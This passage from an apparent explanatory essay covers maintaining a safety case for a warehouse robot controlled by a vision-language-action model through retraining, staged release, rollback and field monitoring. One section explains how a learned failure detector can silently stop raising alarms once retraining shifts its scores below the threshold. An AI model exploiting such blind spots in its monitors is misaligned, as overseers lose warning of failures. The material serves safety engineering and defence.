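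I think the objection succeeds against any case whose authors write all their own defeaters, because they can easily fill a register with doubts they already know how to answer. A reviewer should be suspicious if a register contains forty defeaters and none of them led to a change in the robot, the tests or the claim.

### Retraining the VLA, step by step

Suppose the developer retrains the kitting robot's VLA to fill a deeper tray. Engineers first give the new parameters a version number and leave the old VLA in service, because the top claim covers only the released configuration. The RobotCorp case has a similar rule that after an update, the coding agent may propose changes but cannot merge them until it has passed its tests again.

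The next step is to trace which claims depend on the VLA. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying each goal after a change as valid, invalid or uncertain. In the table, "invalid" means the old evidence no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true.

| Part of the argument | Status | What the developer has to do |
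|---|---|---|
| Gripper force limit | Valid | Confirm that the gripper, its drive and the command interface are unchanged |
| Stop within 0.2 seconds | Valid if a limit outside the VLA caps the arm's speed | Check that the deeper tray weighs at most 5 kilograms when full and stays in the gripper |
| VLA's dangerous commands | Invalid | Run 299 new encounters without one, or 1,000 with at most four |
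| Learned failure detector | Invalid | Recalibrate it, then test it on the new VLA's failures |
| Protection as a whole | Uncertain | Find out where the new VLA errs, and repeat the 7,488 demands if the mixture has changed |
| Human override | Uncertain | Repeat the drills if the robot's wrong turns look different |
| Simulator correction | Invalid | Run new paired trials, because the correction depends on the policy |
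| List of hazards | Uncertain | Search for hazards that the deeper tray creates |

Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that a retrained component performs as well as the old one. Average performance is not enough to show this. Suppose the VLA's dangerous commands fall from 1% to 0.8% of encounters, but the share that happen with a raised tray grows from 1% to 10%. If protection fails on 1% of the raised-tray commands and on no others, its overall failure rate rises from 1 to 10 per 10,000 dangerous commands. Harmful contacts in 10,000 hours then rise eightfold, from 0.2 to 1.6, even though the VLA issues fewer dangerous commands.

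### Why the old monitor may fail on the new policy

Retraining changes the internal numbers that a learned failure detector reads, even in scenes where the arm moves exactly as before.

Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.62. With the old VLA, scores reached about 0.5 in good runs and about 0.8 in failing runs. With the new one, they reach 0.3 in good runs and 0.55 in failing runs. The scores still separate good runs from failing ones, but the detector never raises an alarm because they all stay below the threshold. Nobody is likely to complain, because the false alarms have stopped too. If the scores had shifted upward instead, the robot would stop constantly and workers would report it on the first day.

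Bloomfield and colleagues warn that any change to a model requires recalibrating a learned confidence threshold, which may be impractical for some applications. Here, new successful runs would be enough to recalibrate the threshold. But if retraining has disrupted the pattern that the detector relied on, good and failing runs may get similar scores. Recalibration would then restore the intended false-alarm rate but not the ability to detect failures, so the developer also needs failed runs from the new VLA to check whether the detector still catches them.

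A monitor that does not need the model's internal details avoids some of this work. One example is attribution-based confidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe for systems with frequent updates. It slightly changes the most influential parts of an input and checks how often the output stays the same. The developer still has to validate it for each use, and like other health guards, it can miss errors that the VLA makes consistently.

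### Staged release and rollback

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, compared two ways of upgrading a simulated robot's skills. One replaced the old version immediately. The other first checked whether the new version fitted the existing interfaces, safety rules, expected behaviour and recovery procedures. It then ran the new version in a sandbox and in shadow mode, alongside the active version but without controlling the robot.

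The experiment covered six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds. Immediate replacement had a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. The staged method had a success rate of 67.4% and no unsafe activations. Even if all 90 combinations of round and seed were independent, seeing no unsafe activations would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of about 3%. Shadow running revealed 40% of the regressions that sandbox tests alone could not show. Rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases in which behaviour drifted after activation.

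For the kitting robot, 50 hours of shadow running would cover about 1,000 encounters and could expose a dangerous first command without risk to anyone. Shadow running cannot show the situations the new VLA's own movements would create, so trials in which the new VLA controls the arm are still needed.

The developer could next release the new version to one robot at reduced speed, then to five and finally to all fifty. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend this kind of phased release, but they point out that several versions will be in use at once and must be safe together. Workers who have learned how one robot moves may misjudge a nearby robot running a different version.

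Before a rollback, the robot must stop safely. Engineers must then restore the old VLA with its own detector and threshold, because the old VLA with the new threshold is another untested combination. They should also remove the deeper trays, which the old VLA was never trained to fill. The developer should rehearse these steps before the release.

### Arguments that update with their evidence

After a few releases, the safety case may cite test results from three versions. Abeywickrama and colleagues address this problem for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in a fixed order, measures radiation and avoids forbidden zones. It slows down above one radiation level, and stops and waits for retrieval above a higher one.

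They modelled the robot with two formal tools, RoboChart to check whether the control logic behaves correctly and PRISM to calculate the probabilities of different mission outcomes. When an engineer changes a property in PRISM or obtains a new result, their software regenerates the corresponding part of the argument. Engineers still have to link updates from RoboChart by hand.

The wider proposal also covers operation. Each goal can include the name of a runtime monitor, a minimum confidence such as 0.95, and the estimated cost of new evidence. A violated assumption or a fall in confidence would reopen the goal. Only the design stage has been built so far, so nobody knows how well this would work on a robot in service.

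On the kitting robot, such a tool could replace "4 in 10,000" with "6 in 10,000" throughout the case within seconds of a new test. The developer should program it to mark the top claim as unsupported at the same time, because an updated diagram can look complete even when its numbers no longer support that claim. The tool also can't detect that workers have started to wear different gloves unless somebody records the change.

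### Field signals that reopen the case

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend early warnings and near-miss detection for systems whose failures society cannot afford. The kitting robot's failures would be smaller, but the same signals help:

| Signal | Claim to reopen | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Workers press stop more often | Controller, or the list of hazards | Review the video of every press |
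| A new kind of alarm | Monitor | Reproduce the scene with a dummy hand |
| A moving arm comes within 5 centimetres of a person | Protection as a whole | Stop that robot and preserve its logs |
| More than 20 encounters an hour | Top claim | Recalculate the risk budget |
| Tape over a sensor | Monitor and evidence | Ask the workers what made them do it |
| New clothing, trays or shift patterns | Operating domain | Compare them with the tested conditions |

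One near miss is enough to reopen the case, but stop presses need a numerical trigger because some will happen even if nothing has changed. Suppose workers normally press stop 4 times per 1,000 robot hours. The developer could reopen the case whenever a block of 1,000 hours contains 10 or more presses. If the presses are independent, about 0.8% of blocks would reach this trigger at the normal rate, and about 76% would if the rate tripled.

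Fifty robots accumulate 1,000 hours after 20 hours of work each, so the fleet could reveal a problem within a couple of days. Over a year, the developer should expect one or two unnecessary reviews, which is tolerable. A fall in stop presses also deserves attention, because the robots may have improved or the workers may have stopped watching. An unannounced drill can help determine which happened.

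Before release, the developer should decide what happens while the case is open. After a near miss, for example, the other robots could run at half speed until the plant director has seen the findings. If she has no answer within a week, the other robots should stop.
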